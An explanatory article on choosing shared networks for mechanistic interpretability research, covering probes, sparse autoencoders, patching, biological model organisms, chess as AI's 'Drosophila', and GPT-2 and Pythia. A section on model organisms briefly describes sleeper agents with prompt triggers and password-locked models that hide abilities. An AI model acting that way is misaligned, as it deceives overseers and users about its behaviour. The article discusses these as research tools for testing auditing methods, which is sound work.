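# Choosing shared model systems for developing mechanistic interpretability methods

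## What a shared model system is

In mechanistic interpretability, a shared model system is a trained neural network, together with its data and a set of tasks, that many researchers agree to study repeatedly and in depth. The idea comes from biology, where geneticists have concentrated on one species of fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, for more than a century. A laboratory that notices something odd in its flies today can often look up the gene responsible and the earlier experiments on it. Some researchers who study neural networks would like to have a similarly well-studied network.

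Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people design the procedure by which a network learns but do not specify what it learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the method that the finished weights implement. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what networks can do and what people understand of how they do it.

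### The basic concepts in one example

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, illustrates one of the field's techniques with Paris and Rome. The two cities can also illustrate the other techniques. A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it continues with "Paris", and given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it continues with "Rome". Researchers want to know how the network produces these answers.

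Each layer of the network turns the prompt into lists of numbers called activations. A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from them. Here, a researcher might record one layer's activations for a few hundred French and Italian landmarks, train the probe to tell the two countries apart, and test it on new landmarks. A high score means that the layer contains the information, but it does not show that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues, who date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, still urge care over what the presence of information can prove.

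With a probe, the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** removes that need. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and nearly all the strengths f are zero on any one input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of activity among the f's. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a **feature**, a property of the input that the network represents internally. If one dictionary entry is active on texts about the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the Seine, a researcher may label it "Paris". The label is a guess from examples, since nothing in the training ties the entry to the city. The features can also change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start,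 which Barez and colleagues list among the method's failure modes.

An **intervention** changes the activations to see what happens to the output. Let D be the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and suppose (the figures are invented) that D is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. In activation patching, the researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value recorded on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If D rises to 2, the patch has moved it 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, so the component evidently carries much of the information that distinguishes them. Ablation is a cruder intervention that removes a component's normal contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero. The researcher then measures how far D falls.

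After testing many components, the researcher can propose a **circuit**, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the task. In the example, it might consist of a few attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and a later component. The heads would bring "Eiffel" to the end of the prompt, and the later component would turn it into "Paris". If D is 4 for the whole network and 3.6 for the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, the circuit reproduces 90 per cent of the behaviour. This ratio is one measure of the circuit's **faithfulness**.

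### Why the claims are hard to check

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained network, so a proposed mechanism can't be checked against it. Suppose a researcher claims that a network links the Eiffel Tower to Paris by first retrieving "France" and then looking up the capital. A probe finds the country in a middle layer, and a sparse autoencoder has a feature that seems to represent "France". A network that had learned a direct link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and that represented countries for some other purpose, would produce the same two findings. The explanation would then be plausible but false, which is why Sharkey and colleagues insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones.

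Interventions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. If two attention heads both carry "Eiffel", ablating either one does not change D, because the other compensates, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time will discard both. The post *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, which reports 37 analyses of networks trained on single-cell data, finds that the effects of patching are far enough from additive across components to undermine the usual rankings of which components matter. The post also warns that a head whose output was already close to zero will seem unimportant under ablation because the ablation changed almost nothing, so researchers have to measure how much each intervention disturbed the network before interpreting a null result.

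A high faithfulness score shows that a set of parts is enough to reproduce the behaviour on the prompts tried, but the explanation of each part may still be wrong. A "circuit" that contains most of the network will score well regardless of how its parts are explained.

### Two statements of the proposal

Networks that expose such mistakes would help. Sharkey and colleagues, in the January 2025 version of a review later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, ask which network should be the *Drosophila* of mechanistic interpretability. They also ask for benchmark networks whose mechanisms are already known. The two requests are easy to confuse. The fruit fly is valuable because of the research that has accumulated on it, although its mechanisms weren't known in advance. With a benchmark network, researchers can check their findings against the known mechanism from the start,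 even if nobody studies that network again.

The other statement comes from Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen who works on neural networks trained on biological data such as DNA sequences, proteins, or gene activity in single cells. Many of these networks learn by predicting parts of the data hidden during training. Kendiukhov's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological AIs* (2026) lists 109 research problems. One is to pick a small set of biological models, datasets and tasks to study repeatedly and exhaustively, so that methods can build on one another and each paper doesn't have to start from scratch.

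Kendiukhov calls biological networks "model organisms for mechinterp in the wild" because they offer fairly clear ground truth, are relatively small and have real uses. The largest network in the single-cell post, a version of Geneformer, has 316 million parameters in 18 layers, though the post's author thinks current tools could in principle analyse it exhaustively. Kendiukhov has a stake in this view, since he runs a research programme on these networks and is looking for collaborators and funding. But the list includes the condition that biological databases not be mistaken for perfect ground truth.

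Sharkey and colleagues ask about a network. Kendiukhov's version also fixes the data and the tasks, which is more demanding and probably more useful, because two groups that study the same network on different prompts may find different circuits and be unable to tell whether their results conflict. Researchers disagree about whether it is wise to concentrate on a few systems, and about how to choose them.

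### What people mean by "model organism"

Both statements borrow a term that biologists use loosely. Definitions vary even over which species count, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). The philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli argue that being used in experiments is not enough to make an organism a model organism. They distinguish its representational scope, the range of other organisms to which researchers hope to extend the results, from its representational target, the phenomenon they use it to study. *Animal Models of Human Disease*, a book in the Cambridge Elements series, describes model organisms as standardised to display general features, with a broad scope, and disease models as directed at humans. An animal can be both, but the book warns against treating the terms as interchangeable.

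In AI research "model organism" covers at least three sorts of network:

- An ordinarily trained model that people study in depth because they expect it to resemble other models. This is the fruit-fly sense. Gemma, Google's family of openly released language models, is an example.
- A model whose training differs from the ordinary in one step, so that researchers can see what the step does. Geneticists do something similar when they disable a gene, and call the result a knockout. "Helpful-only" language models, which skip the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, belong here.
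- A model that researchers have deliberately given a trait, as one breeds a mouse that develops tumours. "Sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, are the best-known case.

AI safety researchers mostly mean the last of these. That usage goes back to the post *Model organisms of misalignment* (2023), which proposed building such models as a new line of alignment research. "Planted-behaviour model" is a less confusing name for them.

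Francis Rhys Ward's taxonomy, *Three types of model organism* (2026), instead classifies model organisms by purpose. Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique. An example is a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Natural model organisms show how a failure could arise in a realistic training process. Constructed model organisms are trained directly to have the feared property, by a route no developer would take in practice. Several readers could not see a firm boundary between worst-case and constructed models. One commenter wanted to add knockouts, and someone replied that these belong under "natural" because they also help explain what training does.

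When choosing a system for developing methods, a model's origin matters more than its intended purpose, because the origin determines what anyone can know about the model in advance. The maker of a planted-behaviour model knows roughly what it does. Nobody knows even that much about an ordinarily trained model, but it is an example of the networks that people actually want to understand. A planted-behaviour model also becomes a shared model system if enough groups work on it. This could happen with AuditBench, a suite of models with hidden behaviours that Ward mentions as a test for auditing methods.

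### Ground truth and reference data

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers score a method. In interpretability, the phrase can refer to the mechanism inside the network, the network's behaviour, or the part of the world that the network's data describe. In practice, researchers score methods against reference data, which are a recorded approximation of the truth. Suppose that someone has trained the language model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome whenever the prompt contains the word "please".

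| Ground truth about | The question in the example | Typical reference data | How they can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mechanism | By what steps does the network get from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"? | A published circuit | The circuit omits a backup component, or its authors misdescribe a part |
| the behaviour | On which prompts does the network answer "Rome"? | The trainer's specification and some test prompts | The habit has spread to other polite words, or never took hold |
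| the world | Where does the Eiffel Tower stand? | A gazetteer; in biology, a database of proteins or of gene regulation | A missing entry looks like a false one |

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Someone may know that the tower stands in Paris without knowing how the network arrives at the word, and an auditor may discover the "please" rule by trying out prompts without knowing which components implement it.

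The single-cell post examines networks in which some attention heads link pairs of genes in a way that matches known regulation, where one gene turns another up or down. But ablating the heads that best matched the biological record did the least harm to the network's predictions of gene activity. A method that picked out these heads would have scored well against a database of gene regulation while giving a poor account of the network's computation.

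A study can also use the same reference data for both training and evaluation. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) took weights from the attention layers of scGPT, a single-cell network, and trained a small adaptor on top of them to arrange blood cells by their stage of development. The adaptor ordered the cells better than the established methods he compared it with, with a rank correlation (ignoring sign) of 0.439 against 0.331 for the runner-up. An expert classification of blood-cell stages supplied both the distances used to train the adaptor and the correct order used to score it. He tested on cells that the training had not used, so the result is more than memorisation of particular cells, but the adaptor could have learned a mistake in the classification and scored higher for reproducing it.

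## Whether to concentrate on a few systems

Researchers can download thousands of trained networks and pick whichever suits their question. Sharing a few model systems would mean giving up some of that freedom. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a November 2022 post by the London AI alignment company Conjecture, makes an early case for sharing. The post summarises discussions among researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. It points to biology, where concentrating on species such as flies and mice produced a large body of research and, it argues, more powerful tools than shallow studies of many species would have allowed. Researchers working on image classifiers had such a system in InceptionV1, the network used in early circuits research. Nobody had settled on one for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

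### Arguments for sharing, and replies

A shared network makes it easy to check other people's results. If one group reports that a particular attention head carries "Eiffel" to the end of the prompt, anyone with the same weights can quickly ablate that head on their own prompts. Neuroscientists can't do this, according to the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Even if they study the same species, every animal has a different brain, so a neuron that one laboratory describes does not exist in another laboratory's animal.

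Few people will learn their way around an unfamiliar network to test someone else's claim about it, even if the network and prompts are published and the result is just as checkable as one on a widely studied network. A more worrying objection to concentrating on a few networks is that groups who share a network tend to share methods as well. Two groups that ablate heads one at a time will agree with each other and miss the same backup heads.

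Tools and background knowledge also carry over between studies of the same model. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is usually of little use for a separately trained model, so a group that switches models has to train a new one. And when researchers find a strange attention head in a well-studied model, someone may already have explained it. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a related argument for depth. To predict how a system will respond to unfamiliar inputs, people need to know how it works as a whole, and they usually can't work this out from explanations tailored to one context at a time.

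People who work with one network for years keep the prompts that give clean results, set thresholds at the values that worked last time, and drop methods that produced nonsense. The surviving methods end up adapted to that network even if nobody cheats, much as a student who keeps repeating one past exam paper gets better at that paper. Supporters of shared systems can answer that sharing at least makes the tuning detectable, whereas groups that each had their own network would tune in private. Anyone can apply a method, unchanged, to a network on which nobody tuned it and see how much worse it does.

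Comparing methods also requires testing them on the same network. Suppose one method recovers 80 per cent of a known circuit in one network, and another recovers 60 per cent of a known circuit in a different network. The second method may be worse, or its network may be harder to analyse.

Sharkey and colleagues worry that such contests may favour methods that suit the small models or narrow tasks they were developed on but fail on the models that matter. Conjecture recorded a related disagreement among researchers about how messy the inside of a network is, and thought that the answer probably varies with the network and the task. People who expect dense tangles of correlations have less reason to look for particular circuits. If the field adopted an unusually tidy network, circuit-finding methods would rank highest on it, partly because of the choice of network.

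Small networks are useful because people can check an answer in them thoroughly. They are better for rejecting methods than for approving them, since a method that can't find the mechanism in an easy case is unlikely to find it in a hard one, and one that succeeds in the easy case may still fail on harder ones.

Kendiukhov hopes that papers will build on one another, but Sharkey and colleagues object that researchers could accumulate many true statements of no practical use. A complete inventory of the attention heads in a small language model that nobody deploys might be an example. The chosen network will also lack some phenomena. Nobody can learn how networks plan from a model too weak to plan, however many groups study it. Supporters can reply that people are bad at guessing which facts will matter, and that an unexpected fact is easiest to notice and explain in an otherwise familiar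 system. This disagreement is hard to settle by argument, but biologists have more than a century of experience with the same choice.

### How biologists came to share a few species

Thomas Hunt Morgan, the zoologist who made the fruit fly famous, began as a generalist. According to Quanta Magazine, he studied regeneration in hermit crabs, cell division in sea urchins, embryos in frogs and sex determination in aphids. In the early 1900s he wanted an animal on which to test some of Darwin's theories, and he heard that fruit flies were easy to keep and produced hundreds of offspring every few weeks. He used them to show that chromosomes are the basis of inheritance. Geneticists kept comparing *Drosophila melanogaster* with closely related flies for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it became a stand-in for other species in general only with the rise of molecular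 biology in the 1950s.

The laboratory rat became a standard research animal by design. In 1906 the Wistar Institute, an American research centre, standardised its rats. The animals varied little, so other laboratories could reproduce results more reliably. Scientists had studied epilepsy in guinea pigs as early as 1899, but over the following century they came to favour rats and mice.

Uniform animals were not enough, however. Gail Davies, who has written on laboratory mice, thinks laboratories need standards for cages, care and procedures as well as for the animals' genes if they are to replicate a whole experimental system. Similarly, two interpretability groups that use the same weights but different prompts and ablation methods share only part of their experimental system.

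Official lists came much later. In 1990 a US government report on the first five years of the Human Genome Project featured a bacterium, yeast, the fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. In 1999 or 2000 (accounts differ), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published a list of model organisms that eventually had thirteen species. Scientists soon proposed many others. They had reason to want the label, since an internal NIH study, made public in 2016, found that projects on model organisms won grants more often than applications in general. The label may not have been the cause, because these projects also had better tools and more earlier work behind them. Some of the money paid for databases and for stock centres, which supply standard strains to any laboratory that wants them.

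By then, most of the narrowing to a few species had happened. The new genetic tools of the 1980s were laborious and expensive, so researchers got them working in only a few species. Those tools attracted more researchers, who built more tools, in what Quanta Magazine describes as a positive feedback loop.

Ankeny and Leonelli give an example of what the concentration made possible. Researchers working on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* identified key genes that regulate programmed cell death, the orderly process by which a body disposes of some of its own cells. Others then found corresponding genes in more complex species, including humans, and learned that animals and plants share the basic features of the process. Before anyone had looked beyond the worm, the discovery of its cell-death genes could have seemed like the true but useless knowledge that worries Sharkey and colleagues.

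Advocates also point to prizes and funding. Yang and Du (2025), in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, count ten Nobel Prizes for eighteen scientists who worked on the fly and the roundworm. They also estimate that 13 per cent of the investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious private funder, use yeast, roundworms or flies, against about 4 per cent of US life scientists. Yang and Du themselves study roundworms, and their figures can't show what the same people would have discovered in other species, since well-funded fields attract ambitious scientists. Their argument about training is more convincing. A single student can cross flies, examine the tissues, analyse the behaviour and test the mechanism, whereas research on more complex animals often takes several teams. A student with one graphics card can study a small network in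 much the same way.

Publication records only partly support the criticism that the standard species crowded out the rest. In the journal *Genetics*, the proportion of papers on non-model organisms fell sharply after 1960, reaching 25 per cent by 2010. Those papers still accounted for three quarters of the journal's biodiversity, and the number of species covered had risen. Peirson and colleagues examined 817,239 publications and found that the use of model organisms had declined from 26–28 per cent in the 1980s to 21–22 per cent in the 2010s. A handful of species evidently did not come to dominate research across biology as a whole, but they may have done so in particular fields. Most of the complaints come from particular fields, such as the study of how development evolves.

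### What the standard species concealed

Researchers removed variation among laboratory animals to make results repeatable, but this also made the animals less representative. The drawback is clearest when mice stand in for sick people. Laboratory mice with cancer are typically young and otherwise healthy, while many human patients are old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that depends on a strong immune response may cure the mice but fail in the patients. Some researchers now deliberately expose laboratory mice to microbes again, because they think overly controlled experiments have become a poor guide to how treatments will work in patients. In psychiatry, mice resemble patients even less. Nobody can reproduce all of schizophrenia in a mouse, so researchers measure traits that both species can show, such as poor working memory, although the link between the trait and the illness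 is uncertain.

Basic researchers have had similar surprises. When neuroscientists had studied the receptor Gr28b.d only in the fruit fly *D. melanogaster*, the neurons downstream of it seemed to serve only to help the fly avoid high temperatures. Comparisons with other fruit fly species later showed that the circuit's structure and working range vary with the temperature each species prefers. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes this case and a comparable finding in deer mice from its writers' own research. One brain region regulates escape in a species that lives among dense vegetation, but not in a species that lives on open sand dunes and tends to freeze when threatened. Further experiments on the first species alone would not have revealed this difference.

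Some phenomena do not occur in the standard animals. Flies, roundworms and mice cannot regrow lost body parts, and none of them lives very long. The flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* can regrow a complete body from a tiny piece, but in the mid-2010s only a few laboratories studied it.

August Krogh, a Nobel-winning physiologist, recommended a different approach in 1929. For a great many problems, he wrote, there is some animal, or a few, in which they are most convenient to study. He studied lung function in the tortoise because its windpipe branches high in the neck, so he could examine each lung separately. Neuroscientists of the 1940s and 1950s studied a squid nerve fibre hundreds of times larger than a typical human one because they could put an electrode inside it. An interpretability researcher who followed Krogh would choose, for each question, the network in which the mechanism is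 easiest to see.

Biologists don't usually standardise animals like the squid or build lasting resources around them, and they rarely generalise from them as they do from model organisms. Yet they learned the basics of how nerve cells in general communicate by studying squid. An unusual subject can yield a general result if the mechanism is widespread, but researchers can't establish that by studying one animal alone.

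Neuroscientists have recently returned to studying unusual animals, largely for technical reasons. According to The Transmitter's *The non-model organism “renaissance” has arrived*, cheap sequencing, gene editing, large-scale recording and software that tracks behaviour let people do nearly state-of-the-art research even on an animal they know little about. One of these tools, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, came out of research on the immune systems of microbes, a subject few people would have picked as a priority. Sam Reiter, a neuroscientist in Okinawa, says people study mice hoping to find something general, and can only learn whether they have by looking at other animals.

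Funding has shifted away from some long-established model organisms. Yang and Du projected that in 2025 the shares of the NIH's main research grants going to yeast, roundworms and flies would be 44 to 69 per cent below their highest levels since 2000. They link the decline to a growing preference for research of direct human relevance. Yet advocates of studying a wider range of species still see a use for standard ones. Biologists at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole who set out to widen the range planned to develop new model species, and one of the organisers thought that half a dozen would be useful and would take five to ten years.

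### Where the analogy with species fails

Biologists who extend a result from worms to humans expect similar mechanisms because both species inherited the relevant genes from a common ancestor. Ankeny and Leonelli add that each such extension still needs its own evidence. Language models trained from scratch by different companies have no common ancestor, though models fine-tuned from the same existing model do. If two models trained from scratch work alike, it is because they learned from much the same text, with similar architectures and training methods. A mechanism that follows from something they share, such as the statistics of English, should turn up in both, while one that depends on a model's random initial weights probably won't.

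Researchers can test such predictions by retraining a network from a different random start, with everything else the same, and checking whether the circuit reappears. If it keeps reappearing, they can vary the data or the architecture to find out what it depends on. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the fly, so they have to compare the species that exist. For now, though, repeated training is affordable mainly for small networks. Few groups outside the largest companies could train a leading language model even once, and the developers seldom disclose their training data.

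Exact copies of a network make results easy to reproduce, but they don't show whether a result holds for other networks. Even inbred flies differ slightly, so a result that holds in a thousand flies holds for more than one individual, whereas every copy of a downloaded network is the same individual. If a circuit is an accident of one training run, every laboratory that studies that network will confirm it, and their agreement will show only that they ran the experiment correctly. The philosophers Levy and Currie regard model organisms as specimens from a larger population, and on their account an inference from the specimen depends on background knowledge of how alike the members are. Researchers mostly lack that knowledge for an ordinary downloaded network. A better shared system might be a small population of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starts.

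It's also much easier to switch from one network to another than from mice to bats. A laboratory that adds a species needs permits, housing and people with the right skills. An interpretability researcher can often load a different transformer in minutes, and the code for recording activations needs little change. The biologists of the 1980s concentrated on a few species because their tools were expensive and didn't work in most others. In interpretability, that reason applies mainly to resources tied to a single model, such as trained dictionaries and circuits that people have verified by hand. There is little reason to test a method on only one network if it doesn't depend on such resources.

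### Chess as "the Drosophila of AI"

AI researchers once adopted chess as a shared model system. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess, called the game the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon published the comparison in 1973. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, examines how this choice affected the field.

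Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, in 1950. He recommended the game because its rules and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. The same could be said of other games, and early AI researchers did try checkers, Nim and Go. Ensmenger attributes the success of chess largely to the culture around it. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, so programmers already had a large supply of old matches, opening books and analysed endgames, much as biologists who study an established model species have a database and stock centre. Chess also had tournaments and a public that regarded it as a mark of intelligence.

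Shannon described two ways for a program to choose a move. It could examine every line of play to a fixed depth, or it could follow only the promising lines, as a strong human player does. He preferred the selective approach but worked out only the exhaustive one in detail, using a procedure called minimax. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, gives each final position a score (high is good for White) and works backwards, assuming that White picks the highest available score and Black the lowest. Suppose White has two moves. Black's replies to the first lead to scores of +3 or −2, and replies to the second lead to 0 or +1. The first move is then worth −2 and the second 0, so the program plays the second.

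Minimax was simple to program and hard to break, and it played better as computers got faster. It needed very little knowledge of chess, and some evidence suggested that programs played better the less they had. After a minimax program won the Association for Computing Machinery's first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger concludes that computers got much better at chess while researchers learned little of theoretical importance. He notes that the real fruit fly also skewed its field. Geneticists who worked on it concentrated on how traits pass between generations and neglected embryology, but they gained fundamental theory.

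John McCarthy, another founder of AI, blamed competition and commerce. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes his complaint: "It is as if the geneticists after 1910 had organized fruit fly races". An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, defends the metaphor by arguing that chess players' numerical ratings can also measure the progress of machines. The ratings were useful, but they measured only how well a program played, and so favored whichever technique won. Nobody can know whether the selective approach would have taught people more if they had persisted with it on the computers of the 1970s. Ensmenger's history is good evidence that a standard task can narrow a field, but weaker evidence that the field would otherwise have done better.

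A shared network differs from chess in that the network stays fixed while researchers develop competing methods for studying it. But if groups compete for the highest faithfulness score on a few standard tasks, oversized circuits can score highest without anyone understanding the network better. Geneticists mostly used fruit flies to find out how inheritance works. The equivalent in interpretability would be to ask why two methods disagree about the same attention head, and which of them is wrong. A run of papers that each report a better score but no new fact about the network would be a warning sign.

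## Criteria for a shared system, and the language models now in use

Sharkey and colleagues would want the *Drosophila* of interpretability to have open weights, be cheap to work with, and be representative of the networks that people ultimately want to understand. Other people should be able to repeat its training on open data, and there should be several copies trained from different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and in training it usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the texts. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, meets only some of these criteria.

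They cite the 2022 post by Conjecture for a fuller list of criteria. Lee Sharkey is the first author of both, so their agreement is not independent support. The post recommends several model systems of different sizes, because large models learn more interesting representations but many researchers can't easily run them. It also recommends checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and a record of the texts used at each step.

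Method developers should also consider whether tools for the network already exist and whether there is ground truth against which to score a result.

### What each criterion lets researchers test

Outside researchers need open weights to intervene on a model, for example by ablating an attention head, or to record its activations. If a company offers a model only through a website, they can only collect its answers. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

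Representativeness is harder to judge because it depends on the claim. A small model from 2019 may be useful for studying how attention heads copy a name from earlier in a text, but not for studying how a chatbot refuses a request, because it doesn't have that behaviour. Researchers can check in advance whether a network has the right behaviour, architecture and stages of training, but they have to guess whether its mechanisms are typical.

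Open training data let researchers investigate where a model's behaviour came from. For example, they could count how often "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur in the same passage, remove those passages, retrain the model and see whether it still gives the right answer. *Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a suite of language models for this kind of research, includes a case study of how the frequency of terms in the training data affects performance when a prompt contains a few worked examples. The study required access to the training data.

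With several seeds, researchers can estimate how often a finding would recur. If a circuit appears in a share p of all the networks that a training procedure could produce, the probability of finding it in all n independently trained copies is pⁿ. For ten copies and p = 0.74, this is about 0.05. A circuit found in all ten copies could therefore still be absent from about a quarter of training runs, by the usual 5 per cent standard. If it is found in all of only three copies, p could be as low as 0.37. A single copy without the circuit is more informative, provided the search was reliable, because it shows that the training procedure doesn't guarantee the circuit.

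Checkpoints saved during training show when a mechanism forms, which the finished weights do not. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that helps to continue a repeated sequence. If "Eiffel Tower" has occurred earlier in a text, the head makes "Tower" more likely after the next "Eiffel". According to Conjecture, researchers at Anthropic found that language models' prediction error drops during the phase of training when these heads form. Checkpoints also provide an easy test of a proposed circuit. If the behaviour appears long before the circuit does, some other mechanism must have produced it at first.

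Tools matter because most machine-learning software is designed to run models efficiently and has few features for reading or changing their activations. Conjecture called this a strong barrier for newcomers and mentioned EasyTransformer, a library that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote to lower it. The library, now called TransformerLens, supports many models, but somebody has to adapt it to each new architecture and check that its version of the model gives the same outputs as the original.

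### Low cost against representativeness

Recent, large models usually resemble deployed systems more closely than small ones do, but every experiment on them takes more resources. It is easy to underestimate how much more, because two requirements multiply.

A simple exhaustive experiment is to ablate each attention head once. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this sweep takes 144 runs per prompt. Meta's Llama 70B models have 80 layers of 64 heads, so the same sweep takes 5,120 runs, about 36 times as many. Each run also takes more compute, because the network uses nearly all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the Llama models have 70 billion. If compute per run grows in proportion to parameters, a run on the larger model takes about 565 times as much compute, and the whole sweep takes about 36 × 565, or roughly 20,000,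 times as much. A sweep that took one second on GPT-2 small would take about five and a half hours on the larger model at the same computing speed.

On the same assumption, the other language models considered in this section lie between these extremes or below them:

| Model | Attention heads | Parameters | Cost of one sweep (GPT-2 small = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 × 4 = 24 | 14 million | 0.02 |
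| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 = 144 | 124 million | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 = 144 | 160 million | 1.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 = 384 | 410 million | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 8 = 208 | 2.6 billion | 30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 7 billion | 400 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 80 × 64 = 5,120 | 70 billion | 20,000 |

Single ablations can miss backup heads. A researcher can catch them by ablating heads two at a time, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and the 70-billion-parameter model has about 13 million. Sweeping all pairs takes about 700,000 times as much compute on the larger model as on GPT-2 small, compared with 20,000 times for single heads. A well-funded group can afford a single sweep on a large model, but it is much less likely to afford the repeated tests that would make the result trustworthy, with thousands of prompts, pairs of heads and several kinds of ablation.

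Sharkey and colleagues also say that one-by-one interventions take a lot of computation. Researchers often approximate them instead. Attribution patching, for example, estimates the effects of all the patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network. It relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, so the estimates can be badly wrong where a large change has effects that a tiny one doesn't predict. On a small model, researchers can run every intervention and measure the error. They would still need to spot-check the approximation on the large model, where the errors may be different, but they would know what sort of mistake to look for.

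### Other conflicts

Developers have to trade more seeds against larger models, since each new seed requires a complete training run. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind Pythia, later trained 45 extra models at five sizes, none larger than 410 million parameters. If training cost is proportional to parameters and every model sees the same amount of text, all 45 cost about half as much as one more run of the largest Pythia, which has 12 billion parameters. The extra models give researchers nine more chances to see a result fail at each of the five sizes, but those sizes are all far below 12 billion parameters, which is itself modest by current standards.

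Ease of interpretation conflicts with typicality. Conjecture gives the example of the SoLU network, whose unusual activation function seems to make its neurons easier to interpret. Most deployed networks don't use this function, so findings on a SoLU network may not generalise to them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, coined the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for work on models or behaviours chosen because they look easy to interpret. The name alludes to the man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Such models and behaviours are sensible choices for developing methods, but they are a poor sample of models and behaviours in general.

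Knowing a model's true mechanism conflicts with training it in the ordinary way. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to contain circuits chosen in advance, so researchers can check their results against those circuits, which they cannot do with an ordinary language model.

The need for existing tools and prior findings conflicts with the need for a recent model, because tools and findings take years to accumulate. By the time a network is well understood, developers have usually moved on to different architectures and training methods. Biologists who study fruit flies don't face this problem on the same timescale.

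Some criteria are easy to meet together. Small models take little compute to study or retrain, and a developer who publishes the training data can also publish checkpoints for little more than the cost of storage.

### GPT-2 small and Pythia

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four models that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Its weights are freely available and haven't changed since, and it runs on a laptop. The main reason to keep using it is that researchers have traced several circuits in it and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations.

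OpenAI never released WebText, the collection of web pages on which it trained the model, nor any checkpoints or copies trained from other seeds. Researchers therefore can't use the original model to study how a behavior developed during training or whether another seed would have produced it too. Stanford's Mistral project partly filled this gap by training five models of the same design from different seeds on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, and saving hundreds of checkpoints of each. However, these are new networks, so researchers have to look in them again for any circuit published for OpenAI's model.

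GPT-2 small is also an increasingly poor stand-in for current language models. It is a base model, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. It can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, and it represents their positions by a method that most later models do not use. Researchers might develop a technique for studying how attention heads attend to nearby words without noticing that it depends on that method.

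Pythia fills most of the gaps in the release. The original suite contains 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order. For each model, *Pythia* provides 154 checkpoints and tools to reconstruct the exact training data used at every step. Because the data and their order are the same across sizes, researchers can study how models change as they get larger. However, with one run per size, a difference between two models may come from size or from chance.

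The 45 extra models help to separate the two. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension, which brings the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The researchers compared the models' performance on standard tasks, their intermediate representations and how their weights changed in training, and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is encouraging for anyone who has studied a single copy, but it doesn't show that circuits recur, because two networks can perform equally well and have broadly similar representations while dividing a task among different heads. The exceptions also matter, because someone who downloads only one model can't tell whether it is an outlier.

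EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the public page for one of these models, lists five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first billion tokens, and 143 at intervals of about two billion. The early checkpoints are close together because a network changes fastest at the start. A mechanism that forms later, and within fewer than two billion tokens, will be absent at one checkpoint and present at the next. To watch it form, a researcher would have to repeat part of the training and save the weights more often, which the published data order makes feasible.

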